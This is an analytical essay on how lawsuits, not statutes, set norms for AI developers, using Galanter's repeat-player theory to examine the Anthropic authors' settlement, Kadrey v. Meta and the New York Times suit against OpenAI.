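# Who Can Afford to Sue: Litigation and Whose Interests Shape the Rules for AI Developers

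## How lawsuits set rules for AI developers, and who can afford to bring them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) train their models on very large collections of text, images, music or computer code until the models can produce similar material. Other people made most of that material, and some of it describes private individuals. A finished chatbot may answer many millions of people, including children, and some of its answers may be false or harmful. Developers therefore need working rules on what they may train on, what a model may output and how a chatbot must behave towards its users.

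Legislatures have written few rules for AI developers. In the United States, negotiation and legal process have produced many of the rules that statutes might have set, according to *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Alicia Solow-Niederman (2024), in *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, describes lawsuits against developers as "privately driven AI regulation". She argues that the judges who decide them also decide who can get redress for an injury from AI and what counts as an injury. Here, "norm" means any rule that developers follow in practice, whatever its origin.

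Regulation through litigation starts only when somebody sues. Suing requires litigation capacity, which means having money, lawyers, evidence, time and a claim that courts recognise. Some parties have all of these and many people have none, so the resulting norms may favour the parties that can sue.

### From lawsuit to norm

The most familiar route is a judgment, in which a judge or jury decides who is right. How widely a judgment applies depends on the court. A ruling by a US federal trial judge binds only the parties, though other judges and companies' lawyers will read it. A federal appeals court's ruling binds the trial courts in its region, and a Supreme Court ruling binds all federal courts.

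A judgment can also be narrower than it looks. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Daniel Wilf-Townsend, 2026) points out that when book authors sued the AI developer Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found the company exposed to liability for pirating books but avoided concluding that training on books was itself unlawful.

Most lawsuits never reach a final judgment. A settlement ends a case on terms the parties agree to, without deciding the legal questions still open. Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* describes the rulings and the payment together as pressure on developers to use licensed data and avoid "shadow libraries", online collections of pirated books, though no judge ordered the rest of the industry to do so. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US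 agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work, also settled a case with iTutorGroup over an automated hiring system that screened out older applicants. AEI reads the case as showing that employers are responsible for what their software does.

A developer can also pay for a licence before anyone wins in court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that thinks developers have the stronger copyright argument, says developers are signing as many licensing deals as possible to stave off lawsuits. It suspects that the existing suits are mostly attempts to gain leverage in settlement talks. If that is right, the suits are mainly a way to obtain licences, and each licence sets the price and conditions only for one owner's material.

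Lawsuits can create some norms without any payment or ruling. A company that faces a string of suits over its chatbot's conversations with teenagers may add age checks or change how the chatbot responds to talk of suicide, because doing nothing would make the next case harder to defend. The number of suits matters more here than any single victory. A lawyer for Mobilization for Youth, a New York anti-poverty project of the 1960s, explained that the welfare department could buy out one client's case and carry on as before, but a thousand cases changed its practice, whether or not the written law changed.

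Finally, a lawsuit can impose burdens long before it ends. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, a developer may have to disclose its training data and its users' records. The *New York Times* suit against OpenAI and Microsoft had produced more than 1,300 docket entries by May 2026, according to Wilf-Townsend, with disputes over training data and the records of millions of users' chats. Developers who expect such demands have a reason to think about what they collect and keep. They also sometimes try hard to avoid disclosure. In a libel suit over ChatGPT's output, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to name each member of one of its companies to show that the case belonged in federal court. OpenAI withdrew its request for a federal forum, as Solow-Niederman recounts, and the case went back to state court.

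### Repeat players and one-shotters

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), Marc Galanter asked how a legal system that formally treats everyone alike could still favour the rich and powerful. He started with the people and sorted them by how often they go to court, whereas most analyses started with the rules.

A pure repeat player has had many similar cases and expects more, has little at stake in any one of them, and has the resources to pursue its long-run interests. Insurance companies and prosecutors are examples. A one-shotter rarely goes to court, and has a claim that is either very large relative to their means, such as one for a serious injury, or too small to be worth the cost of enforcing. Galanter's examples of people with such small claims were a shopper given less than the weight they paid for and an owner of performing rights in music.

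He listed nine advantages of the repeat player, five of which come from practice and scale. The repeat player writes the contract and builds a useful record before any dispute arises. It has specialists at hand and spreads their cost over many cases. It gets to know the people who run the courts. Its need to keep up a reputation as a fighter makes its threats believable. It can also risk losing one case to do better over many. An insurer that loses a trial can recover the money over the next hundred, while an accident victim has only one.

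The other four advantages concern the rules. Repeat players can lobby for favourable rules or use litigation to get them. They are better at telling which rules will change daily practice, so they can concede a symbolic defeat and keep what matters. Once they have a favourable rule, they can pay to make sure people obey it.

Playing for rules through litigation is the most important of these for AI. A repeat player settles the cases it expects to lose and fights the ones it expects to win. Galanter's best illustration comes from a study of car manufacturers and their dealers, who could sue under a law that required manufacturers to act in good faith. A manufacturer could sensibly spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case that it could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide all its later dealings. Manufacturers settled where the facts favoured the dealer and fought where they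 did not, and the dealers, who wanted money, took the settlements. The judges may have been fair, but the manufacturers chose which cases reached them, so the precedents favoured the manufacturers.

Courts add to the advantage in Galanter's account because they are passive and overloaded. They wait for a party to bring a case and leave each side to gather its own evidence. Long queues protect "the possessor", the party that already has the money or the goods. AI developers are possessors because they trained their models before anybody sued. Wilf-Townsend makes a modern version of this argument. He cites a count of 105 copyright suits that copyright owners and others had filed against AI companies by spring 2026, and the industry grew while these suits moved slowly. The AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026 would rank 25th in the world if it were a country's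 output. He thinks few judges will want to upset an industry of that size over a debatable point of copyright. He does not object to that likely result, since he hopes training will count as lawful. He also grants that delay can work against AI, because a hospital unsure who pays for a machine's mistake may not use the machine.

Galanter distinguished repeat players from the rich. A habitual drunk is often in court and gains nothing from the experience, while a wealthy person may be sued once in a lifetime. A one-shotter even has one advantage, being free to do maximum damage without worrying about future dealings with the opponent. The theory has held up reasonably well. Epp (1999), in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"*, reports a large body of supporting research, though Lempert (1999), in *A Classic at 25*, objects that nobody has separated the effect of repeat playing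 from that of wealth and power.

Galanter considered four kinds of reform: better rules, more courts, more legal services, and organisation of the "have-nots" themselves. He had least faith in better rules alone. After tenants in Detroit gained new legal defences against eviction, they raised them in only 3% of cases, and landlords still got everything they asked for in 97%. He thought organisation was more promising because it turns one-shotters into a repeat player. His examples included trade unions, civil liberties groups that sponsor cases, and ASCAP, a collecting society that licenses and enforces copyrights for many creators.

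### The arithmetic of a small claim

A claimant who cares only about money will sue if *p* × *A* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of winning, *A* is the award and *c* is the cost of suing.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has used an illustrator's drawings without permission, and she would receive $2,000 if she won in court. She has an even chance of winning, so the claim is worth $1,000 to her on average. A lawsuit against a large company that fights back might cost $300,000. That cost will keep her from suing, whatever the merits of her complaint.

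Now suppose that 25,000 illustrators have the same claim and pool their claims in one case. The award rises to $50 million and its average value to $25 million. The cost also rises, say to $3 million, because the company will fight harder, but it does not rise 25,000-fold because everyone can use the same evidence about how the company trained its model. Claims that were not worth bringing separately are now worth, together, more than eight times what they cost to bring.

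The illustrators still need somebody to put up the $3 million. Usually a law firm does this in return for a contingency fee, a share of the recovery that it collects only if it wins. With a fee of 25%, the firm would earn $12.5 million for a win, or $6.25 million on average, so it takes the case. If the judge admits only 10,000 illustrators, their pooled claims are still worth $10 million on average, far above the cost, but the firm's average fee falls to $2.5 million, below the cost, and it turns the case down. At these figures, the firm needs at least 12,000 members to break even on average, so the judge's decision about who belongs to the group can determine whether the case goes ahead.

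Pooling also raises the stakes for the defendant until, in Galanter's terms, a repeat player can no longer risk playing the odds. He quoted an opponent of pooled lawsuits who complained that a firm with a billion dollars in assets would settle a case in which it could owe two billion, even if it had only a slight chance of losing.

### Why the many do not organise themselves

People with small claims usually don't pool them unprompted, even though pooling works well. Mancur Olson (1965) explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action*. Everyone in a group gains from a shared benefit whether or not they contributed to it, so each member would rather leave the contributing to others. Olson concluded that large groups will not act in their shared interest unless something forces their members to contribute or rewards them separately for doing so.

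Small groups are different, and Olson expressed the difference as a formula. Let *V* be the value of the benefit to the whole group, *C* its cost, and *F* the fraction of the value that goes to one particular member. That member will pay for the benefit alone if *F* is greater than *C*/*V*. Suppose that a ruling in favour of copyright owners would be worth $100 million to them in total and would cost $4 million to win. A publisher with a tenth of the total gains $10 million and will sue even if no one else contributes. If 100,000 writers share the whole sum equally, each gains $1,000 and none will sue alone. An interest like the writers', which many people share but few have reason to pursue, is called a diffuse interest.

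Olson argued that when a group has one large member, that member bears most of the cost of a shared benefit and the small ones ride free. He called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. In copyright suits, how much the small benefit depends a good deal on how the case ends. If a publisher wins on appeal, every novelist and blogger with a similar claim benefits too, but if it settles for a licence, only the publisher is paid.

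Some evidence goes against Olson. Oliver (2014), in *Paradox of Group Size*, notes that very large constituencies, such as women or African Americans, have produced much larger social movements in the United States than small ones have. A big group has more resources and more people who might be willing to contribute. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports laboratory experiments in which groups of up to 100 people provided a shared good much as small groups did, although each contribution made almost no difference. Those groups were far smaller than the millions of people whose posts or photographs went into a training set. Oliver's point applies better to lawsuits, since a handful of determined people can start one, and a larger group is more likely to include them.

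### The legal devices

Several features of US law change the arithmetic, some by making claims cheaper or larger and others by ruling them out.

The class action is the main way to pool claims. A few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim, and a judge must agree that the claims are similar enough to try together. The class definition determines who is included. In a class action for damages, members receive notice and may opt out. Those who do nothing share in the result and lose the right to sue separately over the same claim. This largely solves Olson's problem, because membership is automatic and the lawyer's fee pays someone to do the work. The Anthropic settlement covered roughly 500,000 works at about $3,000 each. Some 350 authors opted out, according to the law firm Jones Walker, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Many customers cannot bring class actions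 because their contracts require individual arbitration.

Statutory damages, which are sums the law sets for each violation and awards without proof of actual loss, make small claims larger. In US copyright law they normally run from $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. To qualify, the owner must generally have registered the work with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began, or within three months of first publication. An owner who registers later can still sue, but only for actual losses and the infringer's profits, and cannot recover lawyers' fees. Publishing houses routinely register their books, but an illustrator who posts drawings online often does not, so the same right may be worth much less to the illustrator in court.

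Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 is attractive to copyright owners who never registered their work, because they can still seek statutory damages under it. It forbids people to remove copyright information, such as an author's name or the terms of a licence, when they know or should know that doing so will help or hide infringement. Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. The comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors also included a section 1202 claim alongside ordinary infringement claims when they sued OpenAI in 2023.

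Developers plead fair use against all copyright claims. This US doctrine permits some copying without permission, and judges applying it weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. Congress wrote the doctrine into the Copyright Act in 1976 but left courts free to adapt it case by case. Since each ruling shapes the next, Galanter would expect the choice of cases to matter in fair use.

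To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury, and some claims fail this test. Solow-Niederman notes that courts tend to dismiss privacy claims on this ground. In 2023, for example, a court dismissed the privacy claims of programmers who had sued the code-hosting company GitHub without identifying the private information at issue. Some laws also lack a private right of action, which would let individuals sue over violations, so enforcement falls to public officials.

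State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states, can sue in the state's name to protect residents generally. They don't need a paying client or a class of plaintiffs, and they can seek penalties and court orders. Galanter valued this route but thought it weak, because officials lack the money to enforce all the laws they are responsible for and tend to be lenient with respectable institutions. He quoted an Arizona attorney general who discovered, to his chagrin, that "anybody who is anybody" sat on the board of a hospital his own staff was investigating.

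### A hypothesis and its rival

Applied to AI, these arguments suggest the hypothesis that norms for developers favour the parties with the capacity to litigate. If so, when two sides with unequal resources contest a rule, the better-resourced side will get the rule it wants, including details that suit its interests, such as which works qualify for payment. Affected people outside the case will get little. Solow-Niederman similarly worried that economically lucrative sectors, such as established authors and artists, were bringing most of the claims in the early suits.

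Two kinds of cases would count against the hypothesis that lawsuits produce rules favoring those who can afford to litigate. In one, a bereaved family wins a rule that a very rich company resisted. In the other, a wealthy plaintiff's case leaves unrepresented people better protected. A loose version of the hypothesis is almost impossible to refute. The developer is usually richer than whoever sues it, so a developer's victory fits, and a large publisher's victory can be made to fit as well. It is more useful to compare claimants who have the same complaint but unequal means.

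A rival explanation is that courts recognise some harms and not others, however much money the plaintiff has. Copying property is an old wrong with a known remedy, but existing law fits much less well when people lose work to a machine trained on their own output or find their private lives in a training set. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of AI in federal court opinions, finds that plaintiffs must translate their grievances into existing legal theories, each with its own thresholds and defences, and warns that some victims may struggle to find recourse. Chelle and Ahmad (2026), in *AI Regulation Report*, similarly find the law more stable in familiar areas such as copyright and discrimination than in speech, privacy and authorship. On this view, book publishers do well because they own copyrights, and a poor author with a registered copyright should do well too.

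The two explanations are not fully independent. Galanter thought that legal rules themselves tend to favour older and culturally dominant interests, and that repeat players lobby for the rules they want. Some doctrine that looks neutral may therefore result from earlier contests over money. Still, particular cases can support one explanation over the other. If a rich company loses because no law covers its complaint, while a person of modest means wins because a statute names the injury and sets damages for it, the law's categories explain the results. Resources are the better explanation when two owners of the same kind of property make the same complaint and only the larger owner gets paid.

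## Book authors against Anthropic: a class action that paid some of those affected

In August 2024 three writers sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, for copying their books without permission. Andrea Bartz writes thrillers, and Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson write non-fiction. They were one-shotters in Galanter's sense, while Anthropic had revenue of more than a billion dollars a year. Anthropic won the ruling that mattered most to its business, but despite its greater wealth it lost another and agreed to pay $1.5 billion to the owners of 482,460 books. The owners of perhaps several million other books that Anthropic had taken from the same pirate sites got nothing.

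### One ruling for training, another for piracy

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), written by Judge William Alsup, describes how Anthropic acquired its books. In early 2021 a co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million files from copies of Library Genesis, a pirate site, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic could have bought many of these books, but Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog". Later the company grew nervous about training on pirated books, and in 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, a former head of partnerships at Google's book-scanning project. Turvey asked major publishers about licences, let the talks lapse, and bought millions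 of printed books instead, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

Anthropic asked Alsup to rule on fair use before he decided whether the case could become a class action. He did so on 23 June 2025, judging each use of the books separately.

Alsup held that training was fair use. He compared a model to a person who reads the classics, absorbs their style and writes something new, and he found it unthinkable to charge such a reader each time they remembered a book. The writers argued that models would flood the market with competing books, and Alsup answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same. They also argued that training without permission cost them licence fees. He accepted that a market for such licences could develop, but held that copyright law did not entitle authors to it. He stressed that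 the writers had never alleged that Claude reproduced their books for users, and that such a case would be different.

He also approved of the scanning. Anthropic had paid for each printed copy and replaced it with a single digital one.

Alsup ruled differently on the pirated files. Anthropic meant to keep them "forever", including those it had decided never to train on, and he saw this as building a library without paying for the books. He reasoned that every pirated file had displaced a sale. Buying a copy later would not excuse the theft, though it might reduce the damages, and he ordered a trial on what Anthropic owed.

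### How the class definition chose its members

A trial limited to the three writers would have posed little financial risk to Anthropic. The company had pirated six of their titles, and the legal maximum was $150,000 a work, so it would have owed at most $900,000.

On 17 July 2025 Alsup certified a class, which raised the sum at risk to many billions of dollars. Anthropic had argued that the size of the potential damages was itself a reason to refuse certification. Alsup rejected this because appeal court precedent treats refusal on that ground as contrary to the purpose of class actions, according to JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy* (2025). The company's lawyer Douglas Winthrop had also argued that authors should sue individually, since statutory damages already make each case worth bringing, as the Daily Journal reported in *Judge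 certifies class against Anthropic for copyright infringement*.

The class was much narrower than the writers' lawyers had wanted. They had also asked for a class of copyright owners whose printed books Anthropic had bought and scanned, but Alsup refused because he had just found the scanning lawful. The *Order on Class Certification* (2025) set out requirements for belonging to the class, each of which had a practical reason and left some owners out.

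| Requirement | Alsup's reason | Owners it left out |
|---|---|---|
| The file came from LibGen or PiLiMi | Both sites had catalogues that could identify the books | Those whose books Anthropic took only from Books3, where some file names were as vague as "math" |
| The book had an ISBN (the publishing trade's standard number) or an ASIN (Amazon's) | The number leads to the copyright registration | Those whose books had neither, such as many older titles |
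| The owner registered it in the US within five years of publication | Courts presume that such a registration is valid | Late registrants |
| The owner registered it before Anthropic downloaded it, or within three months of publication | Every member could then claim statutory damages | Late registrants and those who never registered |

The last requirement also avoided a conflict of interest within the class. Owners entitled to statutory damages would have wanted different things from a settlement than owners limited to their actual losses, whom Alsup excluded.

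The Association of American Publishers warned its readers that the class excluded any book published or registered after July 2022, and that the cut-off for some books was June 2021.

These tests left 482,460 works. That number can't be compared directly with the "over seven million" pirated copies in the June ruling, because Anthropic had more than one copy of some works. It had five copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd* and five of Graeber's *The Good Nurse*. It had tried to avoid duplicates by taking from PiLiMi only what it had not already taken from LibGen, but when its expert tested 82 popular titles, each of the three collections contained between 65 and 78 of them. Neither side counted the overlap properly. Anthropic's estimate of possible damages assumed five million different works. If that figure is right, fewer than one in ten reached the list.

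Some of the missing nine-tenths had no owner with a complaint. *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), by Authors Alliance, a non-profit that favours wide access to books, points out that the pirate sites also held openly licensed works and books substantially in the public domain. But many others belonged to people who had the same grievance as Bartz but no copyright registration, often because someone else had failed to register the book. *Anthropic Settlement Update*, from Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad publishing deals, quotes a novelist who received nothing for three of her books because her first publisher had not registered them. Alsup noted that some self-published authors give a book an Amazon number and never register it.

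The pattern fits the view that legal categories determine who gets paid. A little-known novelist with a registered book received as much per title as a famous one, regardless of what either could have spent on lawyers. But registering is easier for a publishing house than for a writer working alone, who has to know the rule exists and pay the fee years before anything goes wrong.

Authors Alliance objected instead that three trade-book authors and their companies were now speaking for millions of people, including academics who write to be read and may like AI tools. Alsup had also drafted the class definition himself after the two sides filed their arguments, so neither had a proper chance to comment on it. He answered that the dissenting academics could opt out and let Anthropic have their books for free. That works for people who hear about the case and act in time, but everyone else stays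 in the class by default.

### Outsiders who asked to come in

Anthropic signed a term sheet for the settlement on 25 August 2025, 39 days after Alsup certified the class. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, addressed 54 objections and comments in her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Many came from people who wanted to be in the class. Eight Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi, asked her to widen the class definition or the list of works. So did authors who had not registered their books, and others who thought the lawyers had missed eligible titles.

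She refused, and her reason for those outside the class was procedural. Under the federal rules, only class members may object to a class settlement, because only members are bound by it. An owner whose book is not on the list can still sue Anthropic separately, even if the book meets every other test. She also explained the registration rule to the objectors, repeating Alsup's reasons about evidence and statutory damages.

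The right to sue separately is worth much less to owners without timely registration, who cannot claim statutory damages. Alsup had already suggested that the price Anthropic later paid for a printed copy of the same book might be evidence of their actual losses. Unless a court accepts a lost licence fee as the measure instead, an Italian publisher suing in California could recover only about the price of the printed books. Owners who had registered in time but whose books were missing from the list can still ask for up to $150,000 a work.

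In *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval*, Authors Alliance thought the most substantial objections had come from these outsiders, and that the judge's reminder might prompt more of them to sue. Some owners were already suing, including the company behind the *Chicken Soup for the Soul* books. A company that owns a long-running series is better placed to sue than an author with one unregistered memoir.

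### What a book earned and what it cost to sue

The $1.5 billion settlement comes to about $3,100 for each of the 482,460 works before costs. Alsup had granted preliminary approval on the basis of roughly that figure. In the *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025), he noted that this amount was four times the $750 that courts most often award in copyright cases.

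By 16 April 2026 owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list, a rate that most class actions never approach. The rate counts works and not people, so a publisher that claimed its whole catalogue raised it considerably. Because Anthropic gets no money back, the unclaimed share goes to those who did claim, and this happened to cover the costs:

| | Total | Per claimed work |
|---|---|---|
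| Settlement fund | $1,500.0 million | $3,405 |
| Lawyers' fees | $101.6 million | $231 |
| Expenses, administration and awards to the named plaintiffs | $20.9 million | $47 |
| Left for owners | $1,377.5 million | $3,127 |

Most authors do not keep the whole $3,127. Where a publisher still holds the rights, the default on the claim form for most kinds of book is an even split, which would be about $1,564 each. Owners can propose another division if their contract supports it, and textbooks have no default. An author who has recovered the rights keeps the full amount.

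The split made publishers the largest winners. Writer Beware reports that the publisher Bloomsbury had 14,087 titles on the list, worth about $21 million to it at half of $3,000 each. No publisher was among the class representatives. Olson expected the large members of a group to pay for a shared benefit while the small ones rode free, but here nearly the reverse happened. Three writers sat for depositions and handed over documents, two law firms carried the cost, and companies with thousands of titles collected half the proceeds on many of them. More than 170 publishers did help the administrator find authors.

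The three representatives asked for $50,000 each and received $15,000. Their lawyers first sought $300 million, then $187.5 million, which Martínez-Olguín considered a windfall. She instead multiplied the value of their time, $27.1 million, by 3.75 to reflect the result and the risk that they would earn nothing. The resulting fee was about $101.6 million, or 6.8% of the fund.

Pooling the claims made each one cheap to pursue. The $27.1 million covers 34,381.6 hours of lawyers' time at an average of $788 an hour, and about a third of those hours were still to come when the lawyers filed their estimate. Divided across all the works on the list, that is about $56 a work, or a little over four minutes of a lawyer's time.

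An author suing alone gets no such discount. If a single author's case needed only a hundredth of the hours the class lawyers had worked by December 2025, it would cost about $177,000 at the same average rate, before any expert witness. That is more than the most a court could award for one book. A winner who registered the copyright in time can ask the judge to make the loser pay the legal fees, so Winthrop's argument for individual suits has some merit, but it suits an author with several successful books and a tolerance for risk. The ordinary class member's most likely award at trial was closer to $750, so a class action was the only practical way to recover anything.

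The lawyers were also repeat players. Alsup appointed Lieff Cabraser Heimann & Bernstein and Susman Godfrey partly because they had long experience of class actions, and they were already representing related parties in suits against other AI companies. Through these lawyers, the class in effect gained the advantages that Galanter thought one-shotters lacked, and it paid for them out of its winnings.

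### The few who opted out

Only 350 owners validly opted out, removing 1,802 works, less than 0.4% of the list. In late 2025 a law firm called ClaimsHero ran online advertisements urging authors to opt out of the settlement. The Authors Guild, the main professional association of American writers, attacked the campaign in *Predatory Opt-Out Scheme ClaimsHero Targets Anthropic Settlement Participants* (2025) and said the firm had no experience litigating in federal court.

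Such an offer is appealing because the notice to class members mentioned damages of up to $150,000 a work, while the settlement paid about $3,000. But a court could award as little as $200 a work if Anthropic showed that it had reasonably believed its copying was fair use, and an author who lost would get nothing. An author who opts out also needs a lawyer willing to see the case through. The Guild had its own interest in a successful settlement, since it had helped to find and notify class members, but that does not make its warning wrong.

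Some of those who opted out had the means to keep suing. Writer Beware reports that 100 authors and publishers who had opted out filed a group of joined lawsuits in 2026. Two of them, the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel and her nephew and co-author, Jordi Castells, had missed the deadline to opt out. Esquivel, who speaks Spanish, learned of the settlement from a friend on 10 February 2026, the day after the deadline. She said that nobody had provided a Spanish translation of the notice, and she then had a stroke. Martínez-Olguín allowed both late requests but rejected the others, including one from a Beverly Hills entertainment lawyer to whom the administrator had mailed three notices.

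### The rule that came out of the case

The clearest norm is that a developer should not take books from pirate sites. The settlement makes breaking this norm expensive and requires Anthropic to destroy the LibGen and PiLiMi files, and any copies made from them, unless the law obliges it to keep them as evidence.

The rest of the norm comes from the June ruling, and authors may like it less. A developer that buys a printed book may scan it and train on it without asking anyone. Alsup's reasoning doesn't require the book to be new, and authors earn nothing from second-hand sales. Anthropic had adopted this method before the writers sued, so the ruling approved the company's practice at the time of the suit and penalised an earlier one it had abandoned.

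Several objectors asked for the settlement to go further, with a licensing scheme, a requirement that Claude credit its sources, the deletion of Anthropic's models, and an end to training on scanned books. These requests would have given authors a continuing say over how developers use their work. Martínez-Olguín ruled that all of them went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. She noted Anthropic's assurance that it had not trained any of its commercially released models on the LibGen or PiLiMi files, which weakens the case for deleting those models. Anthropic had used parts of those collections to train other models.

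Members gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, including for training. They kept claims that Claude's output infringes their copyright and claims over anything Anthropic does from 25 August 2025 onwards. Martínez-Olguín reasonably counted the narrow release as a benefit. Another judge had rejected the Google Books settlement in 2011 partly because it would have released future claims. Still, a member who sues over new training on a lawfully bought book will again have to contend with Alsup's reasoning, though it does not bind other judges.

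### A win for scattered authors, or a cheap exit

In *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), the Authors Guild viewed the outcome favourably, emphasising that the case had made industrial-scale piracy expensive while leaving authors free to pursue every other claim. There are good reasons for this view. The settlement is the largest ever in a copyright class action, and it reached hundreds of thousands of people who would never have sued. It also paid owners a flat rate per title, so a poet with one registered book received as much for it as a bestselling novelist did for each of theirs.

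On the less favourable view, Anthropic kept most of what it could have lost. A jury that found wilful infringement could in theory have awarded $72 billion for the listed works, and the company paid about 2% of that. If the pirate libraries held five million different works, it paid an average of about $300 for each one it took, and the owners of nine-tenths of them received nothing. The writers had also lost the fair use ruling on training, and by settling they gave up the chance to appeal it. This looks much like the result Galanter expected a repeat player to aim for.

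I would not lean too hard on the word "cheap", though.

Even $300 a work is far more than Anthropic would have paid for a second-hand copy. Mealey's *Judge Certifies AI Class, Wants Response To Fair Use Appeal Motion* (2025) reported that the company had asked Alsup to reconsider the fair use ruling or allow an early appeal. Its challenge to the class was also before the appeals court when it settled. The settlement gave both sides certainty, but that was worth more to Anthropic, which could go on training on purchased books, than to authors who wanted a say in such training.

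Authors were divided. Veltman (2026), in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, reports that some thought $3,100 a title was small compensation for the continuing threat they see from AI companies.

The money was also slow to arrive. Two law firms that the judge had left out of the fee award appealed in August 2026, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. Writer Beware reports that a class member also appealed, objecting to the exclusion of unregistered books. Powers (2026), in *Anthropic Settlement*, complained that the administrator still listed seven of her works as disputed even though she and her publisher agreed on how to divide the awards. In November, the administrator said on its website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, that it expected to send the first payments in the week of 23 November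 2026. They would cover about 70% of each award, and the rest would follow Anthropic's last instalment.

### The same complaint against Meta

Two days after Alsup's fair use ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided a very similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and the novelist Richard Kadrey, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training claim but disagreed with Alsup about the law.

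Chhabria thought the comparison with schoolchildren was a poor one, because one person with a model can produce more competing books than any classroom could. In his view, this flooding of the market, which he called market dilution, would often make training without permission unlawful, and developers would generally have to pay. The authors mainly argued that Llama could reproduce passages from their books and that they had lost licence fees for training. But Llama could reproduce only tiny fragments, and Chhabria held that copyright law did not protect those fees. The authors lost because they offered no meaningful evidence of dilution.

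Lack of money or lawyers does not explain the defeat well, since Boies Schiller Flexner, one of the best-known litigation firms in the United States, represented the authors. They lacked the right evidence, such as sales figures or an economist's study showing that machine-written books were displacing theirs. Such evidence is expensive, and no single author has much reason to pay for it, although every author would benefit from the precedent. Alsup's approach would have made it useless anyway, since he assumed that machine-written books would flood the market and held that this did not matter. Because Anthropic settled, the appeals court could not use its case to choose between the two judges' approaches.

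Chhabria had not certified a class, so his ruling bound only the thirteen authors, and he said he was not declaring Meta's training lawful in general. One claim survived, and the two sides were still contesting it in 2026. The authors say that Meta uploaded parts of pirated books to other people while downloading them through BitTorrent, the file-sharing system that Anthropic had also used.

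## News publishers against OpenAI, and the users whose chats became evidence

Authors pooled their claims against Anthropic because few could have paid for a case alone, but The New York Times could pay for its own. On 27 December 2023 it sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and OpenAI's partner Microsoft for copying millions of its articles without permission. Nearly three years later, no judge had decided whether that copying was lawful. The dispute over evidence moved faster and produced a norm about the private conversations of people who had no part in the case.

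### The consolidated case

Other publishers and authors filed similar suits, and the federal courts assigned them to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan so that one judge could manage them up to trial. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who works under him, rules on disputes over evidence. The news plaintiffs include the *New York Daily News* and the papers that sued with it, the technology publisher Ziff Davis, and two much smaller non-profits, The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting.

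Together the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If OpenAI lost and a court counted every article separately, damages at the usual minimum of $750 a work would come to $8.1 billion.

Stein has narrowed the case several times. In April 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) let the Daily News group and the Center for Investigative Reporting proceed with claims that OpenAI had removed copyright information from their articles, in breach of section 1202. It found that the Times had not properly stated such a claim, so the plaintiff with the most money lost a claim that a non-profit newsroom kept. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, dismissed some of Ziff Davis's claims that December and narrowed both cases again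 in August 2026.

Fair use is now the main question. Both sides have asked for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial on points where no important fact is in dispute. Stein had not ruled by early December 2026.

### What each side argues

The Times argues that OpenAI's products replace its journalism in the market, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). This complaint is more natural for a newspaper than for a novelist, because a reader who gets the gist of a news report from a chatbot may have no reason to open the report, whereas few people would accept a summary in place of a thriller. The publishers also allege that ChatGPT can recite their articles word for word, which the authors never alleged of Claude. The Times wants Stein to follow binding precedents from the Supreme Court and the federal appeals court in New York instead of the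 2025 rulings by Alsup and Chhabria in California.

OpenAI makes its case in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a running commentary on its website. It argues that training is a "non-expressive" analysis of text that does not substitute for the originals. It also says the Times got ChatGPT to recite articles only by manipulating prompts in ways that ordinary users do not. The best evidence for or against that claim about ordinary users is what they typed into ChatGPT.

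Chhabria had ruled against the authors who sued Meta because they brought no meaningful evidence of market harm. The plaintiffs in New York can afford to look for such evidence, but in September 2026 OpenAI complained that their lawyers had paid for one of the key studies they cited without disclosing it. The court granted OpenAI's motion, and the plaintiffs withdrew the study.

On 1 September, the U.S. Department of Justice sided with OpenAI in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). It told Stein that the government had a strong interest in a robust American AI industry and urged him to hold that training on written works is fair use. It also called Chhabria's treatment of market harm "deeply flawed", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026). If Stein agreed, authors and publishers could no longer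 use Chhabria's theory of market harm in his court.

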